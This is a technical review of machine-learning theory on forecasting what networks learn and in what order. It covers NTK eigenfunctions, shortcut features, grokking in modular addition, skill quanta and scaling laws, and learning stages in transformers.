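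As an example, suppose the data have two features with variances γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.1, and the kernel has coefficients that fall by a factor of five each time: c₁ = 0.2, c₂ = 0.04, c₃ = 0.008 and so on. Apart from the constant, the functions with the largest eigenvalues are:

| Function | Eigenvalue | Learning time relative to z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 1 |
| z₁² − 1 | 0.04 × 1² = 0.04 | 5 |
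| z₂ | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 10 |
| z₁³ − 3z₁ | 0.008 × 1³ = 0.008 | 25 |
| z₁z₂ | 0.04 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.004 | 50 |

A model with this kernel learns a curved function of the strong feature before a linear function of the weak one. If z₁ were an image's brightness and z₂ its tint, the model would learn to recognise unusually bright or dark images before it learned to tell reddish images from bluish ones.

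### Tests on real images

Karkada and colleagues proved that the ansatz becomes exact for Gaussian data in two limits, both of which make the series terms fall off quickly. Real images are not Gaussian, so the team also tested the ansatz on three datasets: CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They used a different kernel for each, including the NTK of a ReLU network for ImageNet. The predicted eigenvalues closely matched the measured ones, and the measured eigenfunctions overlapped mostly with predicted ones that had similar eigenvalues.

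They then predicted learning curves, which show how a kernel method's error on new images falls as the training set grows. The tasks included telling vehicles from animals in CIFAR-5m and even digits from odd ones in SVHN. The predicted curves closely follow the measured ones in the plots, but the paper doesn't summarise the mismatch in a single error figure. The theory predicts the size of the error as well as its trend. For example, when the target was a Hermite polynomial of ImageNet images, it accurately predicted how many images would reduce the squared error from 1 to 0.5.

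For real labels, predicting a learning curve requires labelled data. The formula for the eigenvalues does not use labels, but the prediction also depends on how much of each polynomial the labels contain. Karkada and colleagues estimated these amounts from 80,000 labelled images, and they note that fully decomposing the labels would be as hard as the original learning problem. Unlabelled images are enough to predict the order in which a kernel method learns the polynomials.

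They also found three conditions under which the ansatz fails:

- The series coefficients fall too slowly. This happens with narrow kernels, for which only very similar inputs have a large kernel value. For a Gaussian kernel on synthetic data with γ₁ ≈ 0.83, predictions broke down once the kernel's width was about 1 or less.
- The data vary in too few directions. The effective dimension, (sum of γᵢ)² / (sum of γᵢ²), should be about 20 or more for the Laplace kernel, and the NTK of a ReLU network is also sensitive to it. Smooth kernels such as the Gaussian don't have this problem. The two-feature example has an effective dimension of only 1.2, so its table would not be reliable for a ReLU network.
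- The data are not Gaussian enough. Agreement was best for CIFAR-10 and got worse for SVHN, MNIST and a table of mushroom characteristics, in that order. The theory therefore worked better on more complex images.

The condition on effective dimension affects how we should read the main results. Before testing the ReLU kernel on ImageNet, Karkada and colleagues rescaled every image to the same length and made the variances more equal, which gave an effective dimension of about 40. The CIFAR-5m images, which they did not process this way, had one of about 9. Later theoretical work also treats the approximation as unproven, and *Learning between the peaks* (2026) states a version of it as a conjecture.

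Karkada and colleagues also tested networks that learn features, whose kernels can change during training. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 neurons on Gaussian data and on CIFAR-5m images. Each network learned a single Hermite polynomial, and they recorded how long the squared error took to fall to 0.1. Polynomials with larger predicted eigenvalues λ were learned sooner. The time was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, compared with 1/λ in lazy networks, so a polynomial with a hundredth of another's eigenvalue takes about 10 times as long to learn in these networks and 100 times as long in lazy ones. On Gaussian data, the 1/√λ relation held when they varied the width, depth, learning rate and batch size.

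This result is the best evidence that a fixed kernel can predict the behaviour of networks that learn features. However, the order comes from comparing separate networks. A single network learning several polynomials at once might reuse features from one to learn another, which could change the order.

### Shortcut features

The experiments so far used polynomials or ordinary labels as targets. Developers might care more about whether a network will rely on the wrong cue. A shortcut feature is a cue that appears with the label in most training examples but not elsewhere, such as water in the background of waterbird photographs. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, February 2026) uses the kernel to explain why networks rely on such cues.

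They analyse a linear network, whose NTK in the infinite-width limit is proportional to the inner product of two inputs. In their model, the data form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters that have the shortcut. Suppose that one cluster with the shortcut has 95% of the examples and another without it has 5%. If the clusters' centres have length 1 and are at right angles, and each cluster has a variance of 0.1 in every direction, then

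eigenvalue = variance + share of examples

The eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the direction of the large cluster seven times as fast as that of the small one. If the developer balanced the clusters, both eigenvalues would be 0.6.

Training for longer does not remove the imbalance. For squared loss, Lim and colleagues show that the size of each direction's weight in the best linear predictor is

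influence = share of examples / (variance + share of examples)

This is 0.90 for the large cluster and 0.33 for the small one. With a variance of 0.001, the values would be almost equal, at 0.999 and 0.98. The lasting preference for the shortcut therefore comes from variation within the clusters. This result describes the best predictor a linear network can reach, so it does not assume a fixed kernel.

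Other researchers had blamed shortcuts on cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, because it tends to push examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. One remedy is to penalise large outputs. Lim and colleagues prove that, for linear networks, a strong enough penalty only moves the decision boundary towards the one that squared loss produces, and that boundary still favours the shortcut.

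They tested these ideas on nonlinear networks with five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Patched-MNIST | Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | Small patch in a corner |
| Colored-MNIST | Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | Colour of the digit |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background |
| CelebA | Blonde hair or not | Features such as gender |
| Dogs and Cats | Dog or cat | Dark or light fur |

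In every dataset except CelebA, the shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images. In a small convolutional network, the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues depended on the patch in Patched-MNIST, on the background in Waterbirds, and on the background or the edges of the face in CelebA. Lim and colleagues also measured a label's "availability", or how closely it aligns with the kernel's top eigen-directions. In a pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels, and the network's predictions on test images matched the shortcut labels more often than the true ones. In Patched-MNIST, larger patches had higher availability.

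The theory predicts that a network will learn the dominant cue sooner and continue to rely on it, but the ResNet-18 experiments did not forecast which cue that would be. Lim and colleagues identified the shortcut labels manually from the trained network's predictions on test images, and then measured their availability. To make a forecast, developers would have to measure the availability of several candidate cues before training and use it to predict which one the network would rely on. They would have to think of the candidates first, and Lim and colleagues warn that measuring availability might not reveal a shortcut when a stronger one is present. Cues also differ in strength, and when cluster centres have different lengths, the feature learned fastest may not have the most influence in the end.

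### Kernels that move

The main objection to these forecasts is that the kernel of a real network changes during training. Simon and colleagues note that fixed-kernel theory often overestimates how much data a network needs because it leaves out feature learning. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared trained networks with kernel regression in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. When they added a layer to each, the prediction errors changed differently. A kernel that ignores training gave errors close to those of the NTK.

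Whether the kernel stays nearly fixed also depends on the loss. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that when fully connected and residual ReLU networks are trained with cross-entropy, the kernel eventually moves away from the fixed NTK, however wide the network is. Cross-entropy never reaches zero at finite outputs, so training can always lower it by making the outputs larger. If the kernel stayed close to the fixed NTK, the weights would have to grow without limit, which contradicts the assumption that the kernel barely changes. The theorem concerns indefinite training, so a wide network's kernel might still change little in a finite run.

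Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a four-layer network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The kernel's top eigen-directions turned towards the labels, especially at high learning rates. At high learning rates, the largest eigenvalue rises until it reaches the stability limit set by the step size and then fluctuates around it. Alignment with the labels, measured with the same formula as availability, rose fastest when the loss surface became less sharply curved, which roughly means when the largest eigenvalue fell. In the four-layer network, alignment rose by 0.029 in six steps of falling curvature, then dropped by 0.021 over the next 15 steps as the curvature rose again. A forecast based on the initial kernel would therefore tend to underestimate how fast the network learns its labels.

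The initial kernel may still give the right order of learning even if it gives the wrong times. The experiment on single polynomials supports this for fully connected networks and simple targets. But without a theory of how the kernel moves, we can't tell when the order will change. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes why kernels move in particular directions as a largely open problem. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives conditions under which the kernel stays fixed or moves, but only in a simplified model. We could measure the kernel after training, as *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) does to find a network's features, but this is too late for a forecast.

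A more ambitious reply is to replace the fixed kernel with a sequence of kernels. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) build the network's features one layer at a time. At each layer, they compute a matrix of averages from the current features and the labels. They keep its strongest eigenvectors, the directions whose squared activity correlates most with the labels, and pass them through random nonlinear neurons to make the next layer's features. Each layer therefore has its own kernel, which depends on the task.

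This can greatly reduce the data needed. In one of their test problems, the target is built up in stages, each simple given the one before. With d inputs, a fixed kernel needs on the order of d⁴ examples to start learning, while the layered method needs about d^2.5. For d = 100, that is 100 million compared with 100,000, ignoring constant factors. In an experiment on telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, the method matched or beat networks trained by gradient descent one layer at a time when there were few images and training steps. Dandi and colleagues also report that individual features appeared at about the predicted numbers of images. Their derivation applies to early training. It assumes that each layer starts with much smaller weights than the one before and that the layers train one after another. Developers don't usually train networks this way.

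Fixed kernels may be more useful for networks that have already been trained. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. If so, developers could compute the kernel from the existing model and the new data before fine-tuning.

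## Modular addition

Researchers rarely know what algorithm a trained network uses, so they usually can't check a prediction of what it will learn against that algorithm. Modular addition is an exception, because researchers have worked out how small networks trained on it find their answers. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is fixed, and keep the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 29, for example, 20 and 15 give 6. There are only p² possible pairs, and small networks can learn the answers to all of them.

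### Adding with angles

A clock adds modulo 12 by turning a hand. The networks do something similar with waves. Take a whole number k, called the frequency, and let ω = 2πk/p. Each number a then has an angle ωa, and the identity

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

turns waves in a and b into a wave in their sum. The network scores each possible answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

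With a single frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbors. For p = 29 and k = 1, it scores 1 and the answers on either side score 0.977. Adding the scores from all 14 distinct frequencies gives 14 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other answer. Neel Nanda and colleagues found a version of this algorithm in a small transformer in 2023, and Andrey Gromov described one for a network with a single hidden layer.

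*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how separate neurons combine to do this. Suppose a neuron's incoming weight for the number j is cos(ωj + φ), with frequency ω and phase φ, and the neuron squares its input. The square of cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) contains a wave in a + b with phase 2φ, so the outgoing weights should also have phase 2φ. In a trained network of 512 ReLU neurons with p = 23, every neuron had one frequency and an outgoing phase twice its incoming phase.

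Each neuron also adds unwanted terms to the scores. Most of these depend on φ and cancel when the neurons' phases are evenly spread. In the idealised version with squaring neurons, two false peaks remain at 2a and 2b, each half as tall as the true one. To check the role of squaring, He and colleagues replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square or the absolute value, but fell to chance level, about 4%, with the cube.

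### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on such tasks can answer every training question correctly long before they can answer any others. Accuracy on new questions then rises abruptly. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

He and colleagues reproduced it by training on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. At first the network memorised, and the only test questions it got right were mirror images of training questions, such as 3 + 8 when it had seen 8 + 3. Each neuron contained several frequencies at this stage. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the strongest one in each neuron kept growing, and the test loss fell sharply. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay dominated and slowly brought test accuracy towards 100%.

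### Fourier features in the kernel

The waves in a, b and a + b are called Fourier features. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (October 2025), Jennifer Lin tests whether these features appear among the top eigen-directions of a trained network's neural tangent kernel. "Empirical" means the kernel is computed from the network's actual weights at a given moment, so it can change during training.

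One of Lin's networks, with a single hidden layer of 512 squaring neurons and 44,544 weights, learned addition modulo 29 from 70% of the pairs. Its kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues, with a sharp drop after each. There are 28 waves (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) in each of a, b, a + b and a − b, so each group is the right size for two of these families. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the top 56 directions scored 27.5 for waves in a, and the next 56 scored 26.5 for waves in a + b. Random directions scored about 1.8.

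These scores show that the kernel has picked out functions of the sum, but not that waves are special. Combinations of the 28 waves in a + b can produce any function of the remainder that averages zero, so any other complete set of such functions would have matched equally well.

A transformer provides a sharper test because it uses only a few frequencies. Lin trained a one-layer transformer with a width of 64, four attention heads and 256 feed-forward neurons on half the pairs. In the main run, it used frequencies 1 and 12, and the top five eigen-directions for its output matrix covered 99% of the space of waves in a + b at those frequencies. In four more runs with different random seeds, coverage ranged from 55% to 99% and was lowest in a run that had reached only 67% test accuracy.

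In both kinds of network, alignment with the waves in a + b rose fastest near the onset of grokking, so it can be used to observe the change as it happens. The waves in a and b are more useful for a forecast because the squaring network's kernel already contained them before training. The first layer's part of the kernel is zero for two questions that have no number in common, and shifting all the numbers by the same amount leaves it nearly unchanged. Waves are the eigen-directions of any kernel with this shift symmetry. Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the use of Fourier features at this point. However, the kernel before training would be the same if the answers were random, so a forecast also has to use the symmetry of the targets.

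Lin also applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 18 layers. The data were 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from a collection of simple children's stories, and the features were 14 grammatical properties of the next word, such as being a noun or a past-tense verb. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA) of the model's internal activations, which finds the directions along which they vary most. Lin allowed each method up to 25 directions per layer and scored the directions by how often a passage with the property ranked above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

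The kernel's best direction scored higher than the baseline's on 13 of the 14 properties. For nouns the scores were 0.994 and 0.964, and for plurals 0.799 and 0.718. On three new samples of passages, the kernel's direction scored higher on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 properties. The advantage is fairly consistent but often small. Lin did not test whether changing these directions would change the model's behaviour. Because the model was already trained, the experiment also can't show whether its grammatical features were predictable.

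### Training paths with few dimensions

Two studies from February 2026 looked for structure in the path the weights take during training. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, trained small transformers without feed-forward layers to find marked numbers in a sequence and add them modulo 8 or 16. Each attention matrix had 16,384 weights, but three to five principal components held 90% of the variance in its path. The directions of these components differed between seeds. Adding feed-forward layers removed the effect.

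Yongzhong Xu's other study, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, used transformers with about 290,000 weights. It covered six arithmetic operations modulo 97, each with and without weight decay and with three seeds, for 36 conditions. The abstract gives a range of 68–83% for the top component's share across all 36 conditions, but the results section gives that range only for the runs that grokked.

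Xu also measured curvature by taking training steps on two batches in both orders and comparing the end points. Without curvature, the order would make no difference. Almost all of the gap between the end points lay outside the subspace of top components, and Xu concludes that the subspace is "empirically invariant". But the subspace had at most 24 of the 290,000 dimensions, so nearly any vector would lie almost entirely outside it. The subspace contained 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the gap as random subspaces of the same size did, which is poor support for invariance.

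### Would a random walk look the same?

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that in a long random walk through very many dimensions, component number k holds a share of the variance equal to

6/(π²k²)

The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Nearby points on the walk share most of their steps, so the position changes slowly compared with the length of the walk, and a few slow waves describe most of the path.

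By this formula, six components hold 90% of a random walk's variance. Xu's study of marked numbers found three to five, which is only slightly fewer, and it used a random baseline for curvature but not for the number of components. The grokking study compared its paths with a random walk, and the difference was large enough to rule out a walk with no preferred direction.

It does not rule out a random walk with a steady drift, which puts even more variance into the first component. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the path of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, resembled such a walk. With drift added to their model, the first component holds about 73% of the variance when the drift moves the weights as far as the random steps do. Varying the drift from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the random distance gives the whole range from 68% to 83%.

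Weight decay alone can cause drift. At the settings in the grokking study, it multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each step. Addition took about 2,900 steps to grok, and over that many steps weight decay would shrink the starting weights to about 5.5% of their size. That movement follows a straight line towards zero whatever the task is. Weight decay can't fully explain the concentration, since the top component also held a moderately high share in runs without it. But neither study shows that the concentration reflects what the network learned about arithmetic.

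An experiment in the grokking study suggests that the top components leave out something essential. After step 500, Xu restricted the gradient to 16 of these directions, and none of the 12 runs grokked. The test was severe because the directions lay entirely within the attention weights, so the rest of the network received no gradient. Runs restricted to random 16-dimensional subspaces also failed to grok. In a milder version, Xu reduced the gradient outside the subspace by 75%, and grokking came 600–800 steps later than usual. The same reduction outside a random subspace caused hardly any delay.

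Curvature may still give some warning. In all 12 grokking runs at the standard learning rate, the curvature measure passed ten times its early level 600–1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. But it also grew 30- to 50-fold on two operations that the network never learned to generalise, and early in training those runs looked like the grokking runs. A developer watching it could tell that something was changing, but not whether the network was about to generalise.

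### Forecasting the frequencies

The equations for simpler networks allow more specific forecasts. He and colleagues analyse squaring neurons that start with very small weights and train by gradient flow on all p² questions. Any list of starting weights is a sum of waves, so each neuron begins with some amount of every frequency. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the size of the wave in the incoming weights, β its size in the outgoing weights, and D the mismatch between the outgoing phase and twice the incoming phase. While the weights are small,

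dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

The mismatch D shrinks towards zero at a rate that also depends only on α, β and D. Each frequency in a neuron therefore evolves independently of the neuron's other frequencies and of other neurons. If a neuron starts with only one frequency, the rest stay negligible during this phase, so the single-frequency weights form an approximately invariant subspace.

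The quantity α²β sin D is also conserved. If α and β start equal, then by the time β has doubled, sin D has fallen to a fourteenth of its starting value. The phases line up while the waves are still small, and from then on larger waves grow faster even relative to their size, as in linear attention. If all frequencies start at the same size, the neuron ends up with the one that has the smallest initial mismatch. Otherwise, the result also depends on their starting sizes. In principle, we could compute these sizes and mismatches from a neuron's starting weights and predict its final frequency before training.

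This does not yet explain which frequencies Lin's transformers keep for a given seed. In He and colleagues' network, 512 neurons share 11 frequencies and every frequency dominates at least one neuron, so the uncertainty is in which neuron learns which frequency. Lin's transformers kept only two to four of 14 frequencies. Predicting which ones would require a theory of how neurons and attention heads compete as the weights grow, when training uses AdamW and only part of the data.

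*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) uses the data to predict the order in which a network learns frequencies. Its theory approximates stage-like learning in two alternating steps, in which inactive neurons align with what the network has yet to learn and active neurons then reduce the loss. The number a is represented by a fixed list of p values shifted a places around a circle. This list is a sum of waves, and a network with a squaring activation and tiny starting weights learns the waves' frequencies from strongest to weakest. The paper also proves that neurons aligned with a frequency stay aligned with it under gradient flow.

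In a test with p = 20, the list contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A network of 18 neurons learned them in that order, closely following the curves predicted by the theory of Kunin and colleagues. Halving a frequency's strength makes the estimated minimum wait eight times as long for a neuron of the same size. A developer could therefore change the order of learning by changing how the data represent numbers. However, the usual representation of a number a has a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere, which makes every frequency equally strong. The theory then predicts no order, and the order depends on the starting weights.

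### How many neurons take part

The number of neurons that implement the algorithm is more predictable than the frequencies, because it depends strongly on the update rule and little on the seed. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. They calculated the effective number of neurons by dividing the square of the sum of the outgoing weight sizes by the sum of their squares. With Adam, the first layer ended with about 154 effective neurons. When they rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in that layer, the number rose to 254. The network used the same trigonometric algorithm in both cases, and test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

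With Adam, nearly all the neurons were in use when the network first fitted its training data. The effective number of neurons then fell to between 150 and 170 during the delay before grokking. Chen and colleagues proposed the noise of random batches as a cause of collapse, but it could not have caused this drop because Sager and colleagues used all the training data at every step. Instead, weight decay shrank the neurons whose gradients were too small to offset it. Adjusting each neuron's weight decay to the size of its gradient also kept almost the whole layer in use.

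The spread-out networks were more robust when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. The concentrated networks were easier to prune. After learning addition, they also learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been idle.

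## Separate skills in one network

If a network learned each skill at its own pace, developers could forecast each one separately. If it also stored each skill in its own neurons, they could delete one without damaging the rest. But a network can learn skills at separate paces without storing them in separate neurons.

### Many small tasks of unequal frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a dataset that requires a known set of skills. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is 1, and its position determines which three of the other 100 bits matter. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. This function, called sparse parity, is hard to learn because knowing any two of the three bits gives no information about the answer.

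The frequency of task k among the 500 tasks is proportional to 1/k^1.4, so task 1 makes up about 35% of the data, task 10 about 1.4% and task 500 about 0.006%. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on this mixture. The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent tasks. The total loss fell smoothly, approximately as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in training multiplied the loss by about the same factor.

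To explain this, Michaud and colleagues assume that knowledge comes in discrete units called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, learns the most useful ones first, and uses them with frequencies that follow a power law. They add that a network needs twice as long to learn a quantum it uses half as often.

Suppose there are unlimited tasks with the frequencies above, and that every unsolved example adds the same amount to the loss. If the first task takes one unit of time, the rest follows:

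| Tasks learned | Time needed | Examples still unsolved | Examples solved by the latest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 10 | 25 | 31% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 631 | 13% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 15,849 | 5.1% | 0.002% |

By the hundredth task, each sudden gain is too small to see in the total loss. Ten times as much training roughly halves it, even though every task goes from unsolved to solved in one jump. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't rule out abrupt new abilities. Michaud and colleagues suggest we could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text.

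Real networks fit the picture of independent skills only approximately. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) repeated the experiment with different Adam settings and compared the results with a "Domino" model, in which finishing one skill lets the next one start. With a frequency exponent of 1.4, the loss should fall as time to the power −0.29 if skills are independent, and as time to the power −0.4 under the Domino model. For the best-performing settings, the measured exponents tended to lie between these two values. The skills may therefore not develop entirely independently, even though the tasks are separate in the data.

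### One equation per skill

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replace the network with a simpler model whose output is

a₁b₁g₁(x) + a₂b₂g₂(x) + …

The function gₖ gives the right answer, +1 or −1, on inputs that belong to task k, and 0 on all other inputs. Each input belongs to one task, so only one term is non-zero for any given input. The loss is therefore a sum with one part per skill, and the gradients for aₖ and bₖ don't depend on any other skill's weights. If aₖ and bₖ start at zero, they stay at zero whatever happens to the other skills.

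Each pair of weights follows the S-shaped curve of a single mode in a deep linear network, at a speed proportional to the skill's frequency.

A real network doesn't start with the functions gₖ, so it has to learn which three bits matter for each task. Nam and colleagues account for this with one constant that slows the curve. They set the constant by training a network on a single skill, and the best fit made learning 22 times slower.

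They then used the same constant for a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and five skills. The frequency of the kth skill was proportional to 1/k^1.6, so the skills made up about 59%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 5% of the data. The model predicts that the second to fifth skills will take about 3, 6, 9 and 13 times as long to emerge as the first. The network's skills emerged at about the predicted times, but each took longer than predicted to reach full strength, probably because several neurons contribute to one skill and some of them learn slowly.

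Similar calibrations worked for the amount of data and the width of the network. About 800 examples of a skill were enough to learn it, so a total dataset of roughly 1,350 examples was enough for the most common skill and 17,700 for the rarest. Each skill needed about four hidden neurons. The width predictions were the least reliable, because narrow networks sometimes used their neurons for a rare skill before a common one. In a small transformer trained on five skills with an exponent of 1.9, emergence times grew as k^1.9, as the model predicts.

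These are forecasts, since a measurement on one skill predicted the timing of several others. But they depend on the skills being mutually exclusive, which the dataset guarantees. In the trained network, all the tasks share the same hidden neurons and could interfere with each other. Nam and colleagues suspect that they rarely do because the network learns frequent skills so much faster than rare ones that few skills are developing at once. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) studies a different idealised case, in which the target is the sum of many tasks that each depend on one direction in the input, so a single example can involve every task.

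### Skills that depend on other skills

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) changed the parity dataset so that several tasks can be active at once. The answer is then the parity of all their bits, so a composite task made of four four-bit tasks requires the parity of 16 bits.

When the data contained the four simple tasks and the composite task in equal amounts, 27 of 40 randomly initialized networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task within two billion examples. When the data contained only the composite task, none did. Probably the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to find a 16-bit parity directly. Networks with a single hidden layer succeeded in 19 of 40 runs and took much longer.

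Removing the simple tasks raised the composite task's share of the data from 20% to 100%. From frequency alone, we would have predicted learning five times as fast, which would have been badly wrong. To predict when a network will learn a compound skill, we also need to know which simpler skills it builds on and whether the data contain them. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that developers can train self-driving cars without a broad corpus of text, so we don't know how often real skills depend on each other this strongly.

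### Skills that share neurons

Another experiment tested whether skills occupy separate neurons. The data contained two unrelated families of tasks, each with three simple tasks and their composite. Michaud and colleagues tried to preserve the network's ability to solve the first composite task while removing its ability to solve the second. They removed the neurons that mattered least to the first task, then retrained the network on that task for 1,000 steps. The network could often still partly solve the second task, even after they had removed as many neurons as they could without losing the first. How entangled the two tasks were depended strongly on the random seed.

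When Michaud and colleagues trained further on the first composite task, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights to zero together, the skills stopped sharing neurons. Pruning the network then left no recoverable trace of the second task.

They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, to specialise it in Python code. After moderate retraining, deleting neurons at random worked as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that no separate set of Python neurons exists, or at least that they couldn't find one with their simple relevance score. They did not measure whether the pruned model had lost its other skills. Developers who need removable modules may have to build them in, for example by masking gradients during training.

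### Looking for quanta in a language model

Nobody has a list of a language model's skills, so Michaud and colleagues (2023) tried to find them from gradients. Two predictions that use the same mechanism inside the model should produce similar gradients. If the gradients are at right angles, a small training step on one example leaves the loss on the other unchanged, as it should if the two predictions use independent skills.

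"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly by the similarity of their gradients. Many groups had a recognisable theme. In one, every token continued a numerical sequence, although the numbers to be predicted differed. Group size fell as a power of rank with an exponent of about −1.24, while the loss curves of larger Pythia models implied −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the two exponents are consistent, but quite different values would have been consistent too.

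Other evidence in the same paper counts against treating each prediction as one skill. As models grew, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues explain this by saying that most predictions use many quanta. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the abrupt drops could be noise, because they trained only one model of each size.

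### Stages of pretraining

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a network during training. One of its main tools is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Suppose the loss near a solution is (u + v)². The weights can then move along the line u = −v without increasing the loss, and making the tolerated loss 100 times smaller shrinks the area of acceptable weights by a factor of 10. With u² + v², which constrains both directions, the area shrinks by a factor of 100. The area scales as the tolerated loss raised to a power, and the LLC is that power, so it is ½ in the first case and 1 in the second.

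The most recent large-scale test is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), which examined how Pythia-1B learns to close nested brackets, using 154 checkpoints. Ji, Wang and Sun identified the responsible parts by intervening on the network, then measured how steeply the loss rises when each part's weights move. Changes in steepness correlated with changes in a part's causal effect, with a median correlation of 0.51. However, much of that correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so steepness is a weak guide to which part is acquiring the skill.

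The skill itself developed gradually and only partially, reaching 59.5% accuracy by the end of training. Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard way of estimating the LLC, which averages the loss over random weights near the trained ones. At this scale, the usual settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. This casts doubt on earlier LLC estimates for large models.

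Clearer stages appear in a much smaller model. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC of a two-layer transformer with about three million weights and no feed-forward layers. They placed a boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model between boundaries:

| Training steps | Main change |
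|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Uses word order and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Second-layer heads complete the "induction circuit" |
| 17,000–50,000 | None identified |

The induction circuit continues repeated text. If "the cat" has appeared once and "the" appears again, it raises the score of "cat". Its heads had already begun to pass information to each other in the second stage, before this was visible in their attention patterns. The stages therefore build on one another and are not independent skills. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still left the fifth stage unexplained. The LLC fell during the third stage, contrary to theories of saddle-to-saddle learning, in which complexity only grows. Other runs had similar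 stages, but Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that every transformer develops this way.

Larger models show a comparable early sequence in their outputs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that the models' word probabilities first followed how common each word is. At that point, regressions on simple text statistics explained 86–98% of the variation. The influence of word frequency then fell, while that of five-word sequences rose.

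The matrix that turns a model's internal state into word scores also reorganises early in training. *Learning to Read Out* places the main reorganisation in Pythia between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training, just after the matrix's dominant directions have moved most. By step 1,000, the matrix of the 160-million-weight model distinguished all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals. In another model, OLMo-2-7B, the reorganisation peaked 1–3% of the way through training, but the peak could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Most of the matrix's features emerged late in OLMo, while nearly all persisted throughout training in the largest Pythia model. An early snapshot would therefore predict the final matrix better in that Pythia model than in OLMo.

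The same paper contains some evidence for a compact component. It used a reconstruction of Pythia-1B's final matrix to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" from the model's internal states at step 1,000. Removing eight features from the matrix cut accuracy from 90% to 49%, about chance, while keeping only those eight gave 94%. Removing randomly chosen similar features left accuracy at 93%. These results show where the model's output expresses the distinction, but not how the model determines whether the subject is singular or plural.

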